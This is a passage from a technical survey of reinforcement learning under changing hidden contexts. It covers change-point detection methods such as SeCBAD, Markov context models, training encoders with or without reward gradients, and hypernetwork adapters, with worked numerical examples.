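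Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) keeps a probability for every possible number of steps since the last change. With each observation, that number either grows by one or resets, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities. In reinforcement learning, *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) describes an agent that keeps several models of the environment, each with its own policy. At each step, the agent commits to the model that currently predicts best and uses its policy. If all the models predict badly, it creates a new one.

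Chen and colleagues' method, SeCBAD (segmented context belief augmented deep reinforcement learning), combines a probabilistic calculation with a context encoder to infer the start of the current regime and the context together.

### How the probability of a change builds up

Let G_t be the length of the current segment at step t, with G_t = 1 at its first step. From one step to the next, G either grows by 1 or returns to 1. If h_t is the history up to step t, SeCBAD computes

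p(G_t = i, h_t) = Σ_j p(G_{t−1} = j, h_{t−1}) · p(G_t = i | G_{t−1} = j) · p(latest transition | earlier transitions in the segment)

The first factor is the result from the previous step. The second is the prior probability that a segment of length j continues or ends. The third measures how well the latest transition fits the earlier transitions in its hypothesized segment. If i = 1, there are no earlier transitions, so the prediction comes from the prior over contexts. Dividing each result by the sum of the results over all i gives p(G_t = i | h_t), the probability that the segment has lasted i steps.

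Suppose the robot has been on dry ground long enough to know that k = 1. At each step there is a 2% chance that k changes, and a new k comes from a standard normal distribution. The robot then gets a reading of 0.5. If k is still 1, this reading is 2.5 standard deviations from the expected value and has a probability density of 0.088. If k has just changed, the density is 0.347, because 0.5 is an ordinary reading when k is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Weighting by the prior chances gives 0.98 × 0.088 = 0.086 for no change and 0.02 × 0.347 = 0.007 for a change, so the probability of a change is about 7%.

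A second reading of 0.5 is much stronger evidence. If the segment began with the first reading, the predicted value is near 0.48 and the density at 0.5 is 1.42, about 16 times the density under k = 1. The probability of a change rises to 58%, and a third reading of 0.5 raises it to 96%.

The table compares the resulting estimates of k with the plain averages used earlier. The third column averages over all possible starts, weighted by their probabilities, and the fourth uses only the most probable start.

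| Readings of 0.5 | Probability of a change | k, all starts | k, most probable start | k, plain average, H = 4 | k, plain average, H = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

After one reading, both inferred estimates have moved less towards 0.5 than the short plain average. The smaller move is justified because noise alone sometimes produces such a reading. If the second reading were 1 instead of 0.5, the probability of a change would fall back to about 1%. The calculation also needs fewer readings to detect a larger change. When k flips to −1, a single reading of −1 makes a change practically certain. A fall from 1 to 0.9 would take dozens of readings to establish, but a policy that missed it would be off by only a tenth of the distance.

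The designer has to supply the 2%, but the result doesn't depend on it very much. With a 1% chance of change per step, the probability after three readings is 93% instead of 96%. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, in a simulated task, a constant chance of 1 in 80 worked about as well as a more accurate prior estimated from simulated segments.

### An encoding for every candidate segment

In the example of the robot on a line, all these quantities have simple formulas. SeCBAD replaces the formulas with two networks, which learn by maximising a bound like variBAD's. For each candidate length g, a recurrent encoder reads the last g transitions and outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the encoding z. A decoder predicts states and rewards from an encoding drawn from the belief they define.

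VariBAD's decoder has to predict the whole episode, but SeCBAD's has to predict only the segment that the encoder has read. SeCBAD's bound also penalises the belief for diverging from the previous step's belief while a segment continues, and from a standard normal distribution when a new segment starts.

The decoder also supplies the third factor of the recursion. For each candidate segment, SeCBAD draws an encoding from the belief based on the segment's earlier transitions and computes the probability that the decoder assigns to the latest one. The complete belief is then a mixture over all candidate lengths:

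q(z | h_t) = Σ_g p(G_t = g | h_t) · q(z | last g transitions)

At step 400, this mixture has 400 means, 400 variances and 400 weights, which is an awkward input for a policy. Chen and colleagues therefore use only the most probable segment length and give the policy the mean and standard deviation of that segment's encoding. They train the policy with PPO, and during training they sample the length from its posterior instead. The two ways of choosing the length gave similar returns on one task, but they did not test the full mixture.

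The shortcut can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the robot knows that k = 1 and then stands still. Its readings no longer depend on k, so the probability of no change shrinks by 2% at every step, and after 35 steps a change is more likely than not. But the probability of a change is spread over many possible starting times, each with at most 2%. Until step 194, the most probable segment is still the one with no change, so the policy would receive k = 1 as if it were certain. This matters less in tasks where every step reveals something about the context.

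Another simplification is that the decoder's predictions have a fixed variance of 1. On the line, the noise has a variance of 0.04. With a variance of 1, three readings of 0.5 would raise the probability of a change to only 4%, not 96%. How quickly a change is detected therefore depends on the scale of the states and rewards, unless the designer rescales them or lets the network learn the variance. The fixed variance didn't prevent detection in the simulated task that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, where most of the probability was on one segment length.

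SeCBAD also relies on privileged information in training. The simulator provides x_t, a noisy observation of the current context, and the decoder predicts it along with states and rewards. Chen and colleagues infer the segments from x alone during training, which saves computation. After deployment, x is unavailable, and the method infers segments from states, actions and rewards. Training on segments inferred from x may therefore expose the policy to few of the late detections and false alarms that occur after deployment. Kumar and colleagues let their robot act on its own estimates during training to address this kind of mismatch.

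### SeCBAD's tests

The first test used a grid of 20 cells. One hidden goal cell gave a reward of 1 more often than the others, and the goal moved from time to time. Chen and colleagues computed the beliefs exactly, without neural networks, and compared two agents on the same path. An agent that assumed one permanent goal needed more steps to detect a move, because new evidence first had to outweigh what it had accumulated for the old cell. SeCBAD's belief followed the goal closely. This comparison checks the inference but doesn't measure how well a policy uses it.

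They then trained policies on five tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The bodies were a four-legged Ant, which moves in a plane, and HalfCheetah, which runs along a line. The context was always something the body had to achieve:

| Task | Hidden context | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Direction | direction of travel | any angle |
| Ant Velocity | target velocity on two axes | −3 to 3 on each |
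| Cheetah Direction | forwards or backwards | equally likely |
| Cheetah Velocity | target velocity | −5 to 5 |
| Cheetah Goal | target position | −5 to 5 |

The three baselines were variBAD, a recurrent policy trained with PPO, and FANS-RL (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022). FANS-RL assumes that the context can change at any step and that the next context depends only on the current one. It also treats the environment as factored, so a change may affect only some parts of the dynamics or reward.

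SeCBAD earned higher returns and learned faster. FANS-RL and the recurrent policy did fairly well on Cheetah Direction and Cheetah Velocity, where a single transition is enough to infer the context, but fell clearly behind on tasks that required several transitions. Chen and colleagues plot an episode of Ant Direction in which SeCBAD slowed down after each change of target direction and then sped up in the new direction, while the other three policies hardly moved. Standing still is the same trap as a = 0 on the line, because it earns zero reward whatever the target direction.

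SeCBAD did not detect one change in that episode, near step 430, and treated two segments as one. The target direction had barely moved, so merging the segments did little harm and gave the encoder more data.

Another experiment helps explain variBAD's difficulty. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the episodes from 100 to 500 steps but kept the average segment length constant, variBAD's reward per step fell while SeCBAD's hardly changed. If an episode has n segments, variBAD trains a single encoding to predict the transitions from all n contexts, although on average only one in n of those transitions belongs to the context the encoding should represent. Some of SeCBAD's advantage therefore comes from a better training target rather than from discarding stale history at test time.

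The results labelled FANS-RL may come from a substitute for Feng and colleagues' method. Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that, to represent methods with a context at every step, they used a version of variBAD that decodes only the current step. The recurrent policy may also have been a weak baseline, given how much tuning improved such agents in Ni and colleagues' tests.

More importantly, none of the competing methods used a short fixed window like ESCP's. The results support separating data from different regimes, but they don't show that inferring when a regime began works better than dropping everything older than 16 steps.

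All five MuJoCo tasks also leave the physics unchanged. The agent detects the change through its rewards, so it must keep receiving them after training, but a robot in a yard may have no person or system to compute them. It would have to detect changes in friction or load from how its body moves instead.

The bandwidth test is closer to that case, because the hidden context affects the state the agent observes. In a simulator of live video calls, the agent uses seven statistics, including delay, packet loss and the rate of data received, to choose how much data to send. The hidden context is the network's capacity and a signal's round-trip time. High delay may mean that the agent is overloading the connection or that the connection has become slower, and the two call for different responses.

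SeCBAD outperformed variBAD, FANS-RL, the recurrent policy and a policy without memory, and came very close to an oracle that received the hidden context. In the plotted example, SeCBAD held a steady rate within each regime. Its rate dropped when delay rose, then returned to the right level after it inferred that the capacity had not changed. FANS-RL's rate oscillated, while variBAD and the recurrent policy left much of the capacity unused. Each policy trained for 10 million steps with three random seeds. Coming so close to the oracle is SeCBAD's strongest result, but Chen and colleagues did not run any version of the method without x. The network capacity was part of x, so the encoder had direct help in learning the same information the oracle received.

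### Contexts that come back

SeCBAD starts each new regime from the same broad prior, even if the robot has stepped back onto ground that it left a minute ago. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* instead assumes a finite set of contexts and learns both the dynamics of each and the chances of moving from one to another. In use, the agent keeps a probability b_i for every context i and updates it after each transition:

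new b_i ∝ p(s' | s, a, context i) · Σ_j p(i follows j) · b_j

The policy receives these probabilities together with the state. The formula does not include segment length. A returning context becomes probable as soon as its stored dynamics fit the new transitions well.

Suppose the robot already knows two surfaces, with k = 1 and k = 0.5, and switches between them with a probability of 2% per step. After one, two and three readings of 0.5, the probability of being on the second surface is 32%, 92% and 99.5%. The corresponding figures without a memory of that surface were 7%, 58% and 96%. Recognition is faster because k = 0.5 predicts readings near 0.5, while a standard normal prior spreads its predictions over a wide range. Recognizing the surface also gives the robot the exact value of k immediately. But if k is 0.7, the robot can only choose or mix the two values it knows.

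The designer only has to know an upper limit on the number of contexts. The model's prior, a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process, favours a few frequently used contexts and makes staying in the current one more likely than the data alone would suggest. A further step, distillation, computes how often each context would occur in the long run and removes those below a threshold.

In the first test, a cart had to swing up a pole while its motor occasionally reversed direction. The model identified the two true contexts, and allowing it more did little harm. With a limit of between 4 and 10 contexts, the third most common had a long-run probability below 1%, and with a limit of 20 it had about 2% before distillation. When the motor dropped to half strength instead of reversing, a high distillation threshold merged the two contexts into one, and the policy still solved the task because pushing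 in the same direction worked in both.

The returns also compare well with an oracle's. When the motor reversed, SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 84.5 with the true context and 85.4 with the inferred probabilities. A recurrent policy trained with PPO averaged −0.2. Its estimate of the context barely changed with the fault, so it seems to have learned an average correction that helps with a weak motor but not a reversed one. On a simulated drone with changing motor power, SAC's returns were 36.1 with the true context, 28.4 with the inferred probabilities and −0.8 with no information. Both tests changed the dynamics, unlike SeCBAD's MuJoCo tasks, but their sets of contexts were small.

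Chen and colleagues object that a Markov model cannot represent how long regimes typically last. In the simplest such model, the chance of a switch is the same after 5 steps as after 500. Two results suggest that this matters little in practice. Their own method, SeCBAD, worked about as well with a constant chance of change, and the Markov model coped when switches could not occur for a period after the previous one. What the agent can remember matters more. A warehouse robot that alternates between two floors would benefit from a stored set of contexts, and one that keeps meeting new terrain from SeCBAD's continuous encoding. The Markov model can learn an additional context without relearning the others, but the procedure is not fully automatic.

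### Clearing the history when reward drops

An agent can also watch its reward and discard its history when results suddenly get worse. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with PACE, an agent trained to work with or against unfamiliar players. In the paper's cooking game, the hidden context is the partner's preferred recipe. PACE's encoder averages over its whole history with the partner, and training never includes a change of partner.

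To test a sudden change, Ma and colleagues replaced the partner after 5 of 10 episodes without telling the agent. PACE cleared its history after any episode i whose result R_i satisfied

R_i < 0.8 · (best result so far) + 0.2 · (worst result so far)

PACE's average success rate was 0.435 when partners changed, against 0.553 when they stayed the same. It thus kept nearly four fifths of its usual performance with a rule that needs no model of change. Clearing the history works well with an encoder trained on fixed contexts, because its training included empty histories but none that mixed two partners.

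The two comparison agents scored about 0.12, but they did about as badly with stationary partners, so the comparison provides little evidence about adapting to a change. A version of PACE that kept its whole history would have been more informative. The threshold is also easy to trigger. If R_i records only success or failure, any failure after a success clears the history, even if the partner hasn't changed and the agent was unlucky.

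A rule based on drops in reward can also miss changes. A robot that creeps across ice earns no less when the ground becomes dry, so under this rule it would keep creeping. SeCBAD could detect the change from the transitions, because the feet would slip less than the encoding for ice predicts.

### False alarms and surplus models

The main objection to change-point detection is that real conditions often don't divide neatly into regimes. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024) tested MBCD, a detector descended from da Silva and colleagues' approach. MBCD learns a model of the transitions and starts a new policy when the current model predicts badly. They tested it on five simulated control tasks, each with four wind patterns ranging from sudden jumps to smooth drift.

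In some experiments, MBCD launched between 3 and 7 policies depending on the random seed. In other tasks, it kept creating new policies until Hamadanian and colleagues capped the number at 7. On one smooth wind pattern, a slight increase in sensitivity produced 34 supposed change points. For one task, Hamadanian and colleagues had tuned the sensitivity on the same wind patterns they used for evaluation, an advantage a designer would not have in practice.

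Surplus models are a problem because each new policy starts with little training, and the data for one set of conditions is divided among several policies. Detection brought no consistent benefit, as MBCD's average return was higher than that of SAC, the algorithm it builds on, in only 9 of the 20 combinations of task and wind. The team's own method, LCPO, achieved a higher return than MBCD in all 20. LCPO trains a single policy and prevents updates from changing its behaviour in past conditions that clearly differ from the current ones. It only has to measure how far apart two contexts are, without deciding where one regime ends and the next begins.

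Unlike in the setting studied here, the agents could observe the wind and continued to train while in use. LCPO's distance check depends on an observed context, so it does not directly replace an encoder that has to infer a hidden one. Hamadanian and colleagues also accept that detection works well when changes are abrupt and regimes have clear boundaries.

SeCBAD is less exposed to surplus models because it uses one encoder, one decoder and one policy for every segment. A false alarm makes it discard some history but does not produce an untrained policy. On the line, if the estimate of k came from 16 readings and the agent restarted by mistake, the standard error would rise from 0.05 to about 0.2 and return to 0.05 after 16 steps. A policy that used the full mixture would lose even less, because the old segment would keep some weight until the evidence ruled it out. The sticky Markov model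 instead relies on a prior that discourages unnecessary switches and on distillation, which removes rarely used contexts.

Neither safeguard deals with steady drift. If k falls by 0.01 per step, there is no regime start to find, and a method that looks for one must either pool readings from different values of k or keep restarting. A plain average over 4 readings would lag by only about 0.015. Chen and colleagues tested contexts that varied within a segment, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, and SeCBAD's performance hardly changed. But those contexts fluctuated around a fixed centre, so a longer segment still gave a better estimate, which it would not do on a surface that gradually ices over.

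## Should the policy's reward shape the encoder, and how should the policy use the encoding?

If the encoder has an auxiliary loss, the designer must still decide whether to train it on the policy's reward too. In the thermometer example, an encoder trained only on prediction kept the weather and dropped k. Reward would push it towards k, because the best action depends on k and not on the weather. But reward is noisy and depends on a policy that is still training, and an encoder trained on it keeps changing the policy's input. Some designers therefore add a stop-gradient to prevent the policy's losses from changing the encoder's weights.

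### Two training loops

In joint training, the program repeats these steps:

1. Encode recent transitions as z, act with π(a | s, z) and store the new transition.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions, each with a history from the same context.
3. Encode the histories and compute the losses of the policy and the critic.
4. Use those losses to update the policy, the critic and the encoder.

With a stop-gradient, the loop becomes:

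1. Encode recent transitions, act and store the new transition, as before.
2. Draw stored histories and update the encoder on its auxiliary loss, such as the error in predicting the next state.
3. Draw a batch of transitions with their histories, encode the histories and treat each z as a fixed input.
4. Update only the policy and the critic.

A stricter version trains the encoder first, then freezes it before training the policy. Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC also train the history encoder without reward, although reward shapes the encoding it learns to match. ESCP's public code includes an optional stop-gradient.

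The stop-gradient doesn't hold the encoding still, because step 2 keeps changing it. Only freezing does that.

### Results when reward reaches the encoder

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, let the critic train the encoder. Their method, PEARL, produces a bell-shaped belief q(z | h) from the history h, as variBAD does, but has no decoder. The encoder minimises

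L = E[ (Q(s, a, z) − y)² ] + β · KL( q(z | h) ‖ N(0, I) )

Q is the critic's estimate of the return after action a. The target y is the reward received plus the estimated return from the next state. The second term pulls the belief towards a standard normal distribution, which discourages the encoder from storing detail that doesn't improve the estimate. A stop-gradient keeps the policy's own loss from reaching the encoder, so even in PEARL only part of the reward signal shapes the encoding.

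A critic needs more information about the context than a policy does. If one context lowered the robot's reward by 10 points per step whatever the robot did, the critic's value estimates would have to account for that context, but the best action would be the same.

Rakelly and colleagues report that training the encoder through the critic worked better than training it to maximize the policy's return or to reconstruct states and rewards, but they give no numbers for this. On six simulated tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods, and on five of them it improved final performance by 50–100%. However, PEARL could also reuse old data, unlike those methods, so these results are little evidence that training the encoder through the critic helps.

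A more controlled test changed only the histories used to train the encoder. Performance fell significantly when these were drawn from all past data instead of only recent data. Histories from a much older policy apparently prepare the encoder poorly for those it receives in use. PEARL also keeps one sampled z for a whole episode, so it cannot respond to a change partway through.

Pu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Based Soft Actor Critic for Environments with Non-stationary Dynamics*, used a contrastive loss to train a recurrent encoder to distinguish the transition that really came next from transitions in other histories. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, they added the critic's loss to the encoder's training and varied only its weight. The final scores differed little between weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. But this version of the task had a single target position,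 and only the starting positions varied between episodes, so there may have been very little hidden context for the critic's loss to emphasise.

The most favourable evidence for joint training comes from Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a policy with fixed weights needs a description of only the part of the dynamics that affects its own behaviour, which they call behaviour-specific context. They trained their encoder, which averages over a list of transitions and outputs two numbers, using the policy and critic losses. For comparison, they trained another encoder to predict the next state, following the procedure of Evans and colleagues, and froze it before training the policy.

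The table gives average scores over the middle half of the results from ten training runs. A random agent scores 0, and an agent trained only in the standard context scores 1.

| Task | Inside the training range: joint | Inside: frozen | Outside the range: joint | Outside: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| MountainCar | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
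| Ant | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Joint training did better on three tasks, by a wide margin on Pendulum. It did worse on MountainCar, in which a car has to climb a steep slope and the hidden context is its engine power. Power ranged from −5 to 5 in training, so the same command could drive the car forwards or backwards.

The joint encoder captured more information about the power than the frozen one. Ndir and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the power from each encoding, and its mean squared error was 15.9 with the joint encoder and 24.9 with the frozen one. The joint agent also earned far more reward during training. The problem therefore seems to be how its policy used the encoding in new contexts.

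The joint encoder learns from reward and keeps changing alongside the policy, while the other encoder learns from prediction and is frozen. The comparison doesn't include an encoder that learns from prediction alongside the policy, so it cannot show which of these two differences produced the gains.

### When the encoding moves under the policy

An encoder can disrupt a policy without gaining or losing any information. In the example of the robot on a line, k is +1 or −1 and the target is at 0. The encoder outputs z = u·k, the dynamics model predicts s' = s + v·z·a, and the policy chooses a = −w·z·s. When u, v and w all equal 1, the predictions are right and the robot reaches the target in one step, apart from noise.

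Suppose training changes u to 2 and v to 0.5. The predictions stay the same, but the policy pushes twice as hard as it should, and the robot lands on the other side of the target, just as far away as before. If u and v both change sign instead, the predictions again stay the same, but each step doubles the robot's distance from the target. In either case, the policy has to relearn w.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, call this problem task representation shift. They study offline meta-reinforcement learning, in which the encoder and policy learn from recorded data without any new interaction. A stop-gradient separates the two networks throughout, so their work concerns how fast the encoder should change, not whether reward should change it. They prove that after one update of both networks

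new return − old return ≥ ε − (2·R_max·L / (1 − γ)²) · E[ 2·|Z_new − Z*| + |Z_new − Z_old| ]

Here ε is the gain that the policy update would bring with ideal encodings Z*, R_max is the largest possible reward, and L bounds how strongly the action probabilities respond to the encoding. The first distance is how far the new encodings are from ideal, and the second, which earlier analyses left out, is how far they have just moved. An update that brings the encodings closer to ideal can therefore still remove the guarantee that the policy improves.

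The inequality gives a very loose worst-case bound. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = L = 1, the multiplier is 20,000, so even a tiny movement cancels the guarantee. The bound explains the danger but is little help in choosing an update schedule.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried five schedules, updating the encoder once for every one, two or three policy updates, or two or three times for each policy update. They tested each schedule with three encoder losses on six simulated tasks, with eight training runs each. Updating the encoder less often than the policy gave the highest average return in 11 of the 18 combinations of loss and task, and updating it more often was best in the other seven. The usual one-to-one schedule was never best, although it would have come first in only three or four combinations if all five schedules were equally good. On one running task with a contrastive loss, the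 return was 208 with equal updates, 268 with one encoder update for every two policy updates, and 188 with three encoder updates for each policy update.

On the same running task, an encoder trained in advance and then frozen led to clearly lower returns than one trained alongside the policy. Both encoders learned from the same recordings and neither received reward gradients, so relevance to the policy cannot explain the gap. Perhaps a policy trained on slightly varying encodings handles unfamiliar ones better. If so, part of the gain that Ndir and colleagues attribute to behaviour-specific context may come from not freezing the encoder.

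Updating the encoder more slowly also helps in methods that learn by interacting with the environment. RESeL trains its encoder on reward, but at a much lower learning rate than its other layers. Pu and colleagues updated the policy every 50 steps and the encoder every 50, 500 or 5,000, and found performance more robust when the encoder was updated less often than the policy.

Pu and colleagues trained the policy on encodings stored when the robot produced them, because recomputing old encodings with the latest encoder made training unstable. As a result, the policy learns partly from outdated encodings that it will never receive in use. PEARL and the method of Ndir and colleagues both recompute their encodings for every batch and train successfully, so the instability may be specific to the recurrent design.

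### Which information an encoding must keep

Supporters of reward gradients assume that knowing the context and acting well require different information. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) define the two requirements precisely in *Observations Meet Actions*. Let C be the context, O the history window and Z the encoding.

- Observation sufficiency: I(C; Z) = I(C; O), so the encoding keeps everything that the window reveals about the context.
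- Weak control sufficiency: some policy π(a | s, z) earns as much on average as the best policy that knows c.
- Strong control sufficiency: Q*(s, a, z) = Q*(s, a, c) for every context that can produce z, where Q* is the best return obtainable after action a.

If the window is ambiguous, the policy can't always identify the context, even when the encoder preserves everything in the window. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one −1, and the window points to the true context 80% of the time. The best policy using that window earns only 0.6 on average, while a policy given the true context earns 1.

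Gu and colleagues prove that if the window identifies the context with certainty, observation sufficiency and weak control sufficiency together imply the strong form. This leads to their method, Bottlenecked Contextual Policy Optimization (BCPO). It alternates between improving the policy for the current encoding and reducing the context information that the encoding lacks, which they split into two parts:

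I(C; τ) − I(C; Z) = [ I(C; τ) − I(C; O) ] + [ I(C; O) − I(C; Z) ]

Cutting the full trajectory τ down to a window loses the first part, and compressing the window into Z loses the second. A longer window can reduce the first loss, and a better encoder can reduce the second. BCPO thus supports separate objectives for the encoder and the policy, on the grounds that a policy can use any encoding that identifies the context.

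They also claim that strong control sufficiency always implies observation sufficiency, but the thermometer is a counterexample. An encoding that contains k and omits the weather gives the right value for every action, because the thermometer reading affects neither the reward nor the robot's movement. However, it discards the window's information about the weather, so it is not observation sufficient. The proof assumes that contexts with different dynamics must differ in the value of some action, which is false when the difference doesn't affect reward.

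The size of the encoding affects whether reward gradients need to reach the encoder. A large encoding can store both k and the weather, so training the encoder separately does little harm. In a small one, an objective that weights all context information equally may again lose k, and training on reward could prevent that. BCPO matched or outperformed other methods on simulated control tasks while using fewer samples, but those comparisons were between complete methods and don't isolate the effect of any one component. The theory also assumes that the context stays fixed for the episode.

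### When the correct action reverses

How much the encoding helps depends on how the policy uses it. The simplest method is to append the encoding z to the state s. The network's first layer then computes weighted sums of the entries of s and z, but never multiplies one by the other.

If k is +1 or −1 and z = k, the correct action on the line is −z·s. A policy that is linear in s and z cannot represent this product. If starting positions are symmetric around the target, the best linear rule is a = 0, the same as without the encoding.

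A common kind of network, built from ReLU units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, can do better. Two such units can compute an absolute value, and the rule

a = M − |s + M·z|

equals −z·s at every position within a distance M of the target. But the rule is fragile. Take M = 10 and a robot already at the target. If z is 0.9 instead of 1, the rule gives a = 1 and pushes the robot a full unit away, while −z·s would correctly leave it there. At s = 25 with z = −1, the rule gives −5 when the correct action is +25. A deeper network could first round z to +1 or −1, so appending can work, but training has to find such a solution.

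Multiplication is easier if z determines some of the policy's weights. A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. On the line, it could take z and output a weight of −z, which the policy multiplies by s. The Decision Adapter in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypernetwork to generate weights for a small module inside the policy and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

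The Decision Adapter receives the true context instead of an inferred encoding. Beukman and colleagues found that it performed better than several alternatives when they added irrelevant variables to that context. This suggests that it may also tolerate an encoder that stores irrelevant details, such as the weather. The finding doesn't cover cases where the encoder gets the relevant variable wrong, as it often does just after a change.

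### One hypernetwork for prediction and control

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, combine adapters with an inferred encoding and a stop-gradient. In their method, DMA*-SH, an encoder reads a window of states, actions and state changes and outputs eight numbers. A hypernetwork h turns these into adapter weights ω, which the dynamics model, the policy and the critic all use:

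ω = h(z)

x̃ = x + g(x; ω)

In each of the three networks, x is the vector of internal features and g is a small adapter module. The networks share ω, but each has its own remaining weights. Only the error in predicting the next state change trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. The policy and critic have to learn to use the resulting adapters.

Sharing an encoding between the dynamics model and the policy works well when the change is a reversed motor. On the line, where k is then either 1 or −1, the model has to multiply the action by k and the policy has to multiply the position by −k, so the policy's own layers can supply the minus sign. Those layers have more to correct when the motor's strength changes. If k is 0.5, the model has to multiply by 0.5 and the policy by −2.

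Several smaller features steady the encoding. During training, the program randomly replaces some of the encoder's inputs with zeros so that the encoder cannot rely on any single one. The program also rescales the inputs and divides the eight outputs into two groups of four positive numbers, with each group summing to 1. Benad and colleagues use the name DMA* for the version that has these features but no hypernetwork, and DMA for the version that has neither. Both versions append z to the state.

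They tested the methods on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, a new set of simulated tasks. In some tasks, the hidden context reverses the effect of every action or swaps two control channels, usually alongside a physical change such as a different arm length. In others, only quantities such as gravity or motor strength vary, and one policy can do well in every context. A task is "conflicting" if no single policy without memory does well in every context. Each agent trained on 20 contexts per task, with ten training runs. The scores below cover both training and new contexts and are scaled by each task's lowest and highest returns.

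| Method | Source and use of context | All tasks | One policy can suffice | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | memory trained on reward | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Concat | true context, appended | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | true context, adapters | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA | inferred, appended | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA* | inferred, appended | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
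| DMA*-SH | inferred, shared adapters | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On new contexts alone, DMA*-SH outperformed domain randomisation by 58.1%, Concat by 11.5% and the Decision Adapter by 4.6% on average.

The clearest evidence for adapters with an inferred encoding comes from comparing DMA* with DMA*-SH, because both use the same encoder design and learning algorithm. DMA*-SH scored 0.80 on the conflicting tasks and 0.76 on the others, while DMA* scored 0.75 and 0.73. Concat and the Decision Adapter are also fairly comparable, since both receive the true context, and the adapter again did slightly better. Amago uses a different learning algorithm and many more weights, so its score doesn't show whether memory trained on reward is better or worse than an encoder.

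Appending an inferred z raised the score on conflicting tasks from 0.41 to 0.72, and adapters added a smaller improvement, so most of the benefit came from having an encoding. Ordinary networks have difficulty with products, but those trained on these tasks largely overcame it.

Benad and colleagues also compared DMA*-SH with a version in which each of the three networks has its own hypernetwork, and reward trains the hypernetworks for the policy and critic. This version learned more slowly and earned lower returns. The result supports not training the adapters on reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient, because the number of hypernetworks also changed. A cleaner test would keep the single shared hypernetwork and let reward gradients train it.

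DMA*-SH's encodings contained less information about the true context than those of DMA and DMA*, but its returns were higher, which complicates the case for preserving as much context information as possible. On a task with variable mass and a reversible motor, its encodings for different masses overlapped, while those for the two motor directions stayed separate. Mass hardly changes the best policy in that task, but reversing the motor reverses it. The encoder thus kept the distinction that mattered for control without receiving any reward gradient, although reward still influenced the data through the policy that collected them.

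One drawback of this arrangement is that errors in the dynamics model carry over to the policy through the shared weights. Benad and colleagues expect this to cause trouble when the dynamics shift rapidly. Another drawback is that the encoder, like CaDM's, learns only from changes in the state, so its training does not encourage it to represent a hidden goal. Benad and colleagues' experiments varied only the dynamics and kept each context fixed for the whole episode, so they never included a change while the policy was running, such as a motor reversing.

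## Does inference still work for parameters outside the training range?

The tests of CaDM, ESCP and DMA*-SH all included contexts absent from training, and all three methods performed fairly well on them. But average returns don't show what goes wrong when a method fails. "Outside the training range" also covers several situations. A value can be new, such as a friction of 0.1 after training on 0.3 to 1. A combination can be new, such as a heavy load on ice after training only with heavy loads on dry ground and light loads on ice. Or the kind of change can be new, such as a delayed sensor when the simulator varied only friction and load.

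### Misreading, misuse and missing behaviour

The robot on a line can fail in three ways. Suppose it trained with k between 0.5 and 1 and learned to apply a push a = −g·s, where the right gain g is 1/k. It then moves onto ice, where k = 0.25 and the right gain is 4.

- The encoder may misread the context. No training target was below 0.5, so it may output 0.5. The policy then uses a gain of 2, and half the distance to the target remains after one step.
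- The policy may misuse a correct encoding. If the encoder outputs 0.25, the policy has to respond to a number it never received in training. Networks built from ReLU units often continue in roughly a straight line beyond their data. Here the line gives a gain of 3, which leaves a quarter of the distance.
- The right behaviour may be missing. If k is −0.5, the robot has to push away from the target. Every gain it learned pushes towards the target and makes the distance 1.5 to 2 times as large.

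When k = −0.5, the policy performs worse with the correct encoding than with one stuck at 0.5. The stuck encoding doubles the distance at each step. With the correct encoding, the same straight line gives a gain of 6, which quadruples the distance at each step.

Three experiments can help show why a policy does badly in a new context. The first is to replace its estimated encoding with the correct one. If the return recovers, the encoder had estimated the context incorrectly. If not, the second is to keep the policy's weights fixed and try many other encodings in the same context. If one of them works, the policy already had a suitable behaviour but did not produce it from the correct encoding. If none works, the behaviour is missing. The third is then to train a new policy in that context alone, which shows whether any policy could succeed there, since a motor may be too weak for the load.

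An oracle policy is given the true context, so its failures must come from using the context wrongly or from never having learned the behaviour that context requires. If the oracle is trained separately from the policy that infers the context, the performance gap between them also reflects every other way they differ.

### A hundred unusual cars

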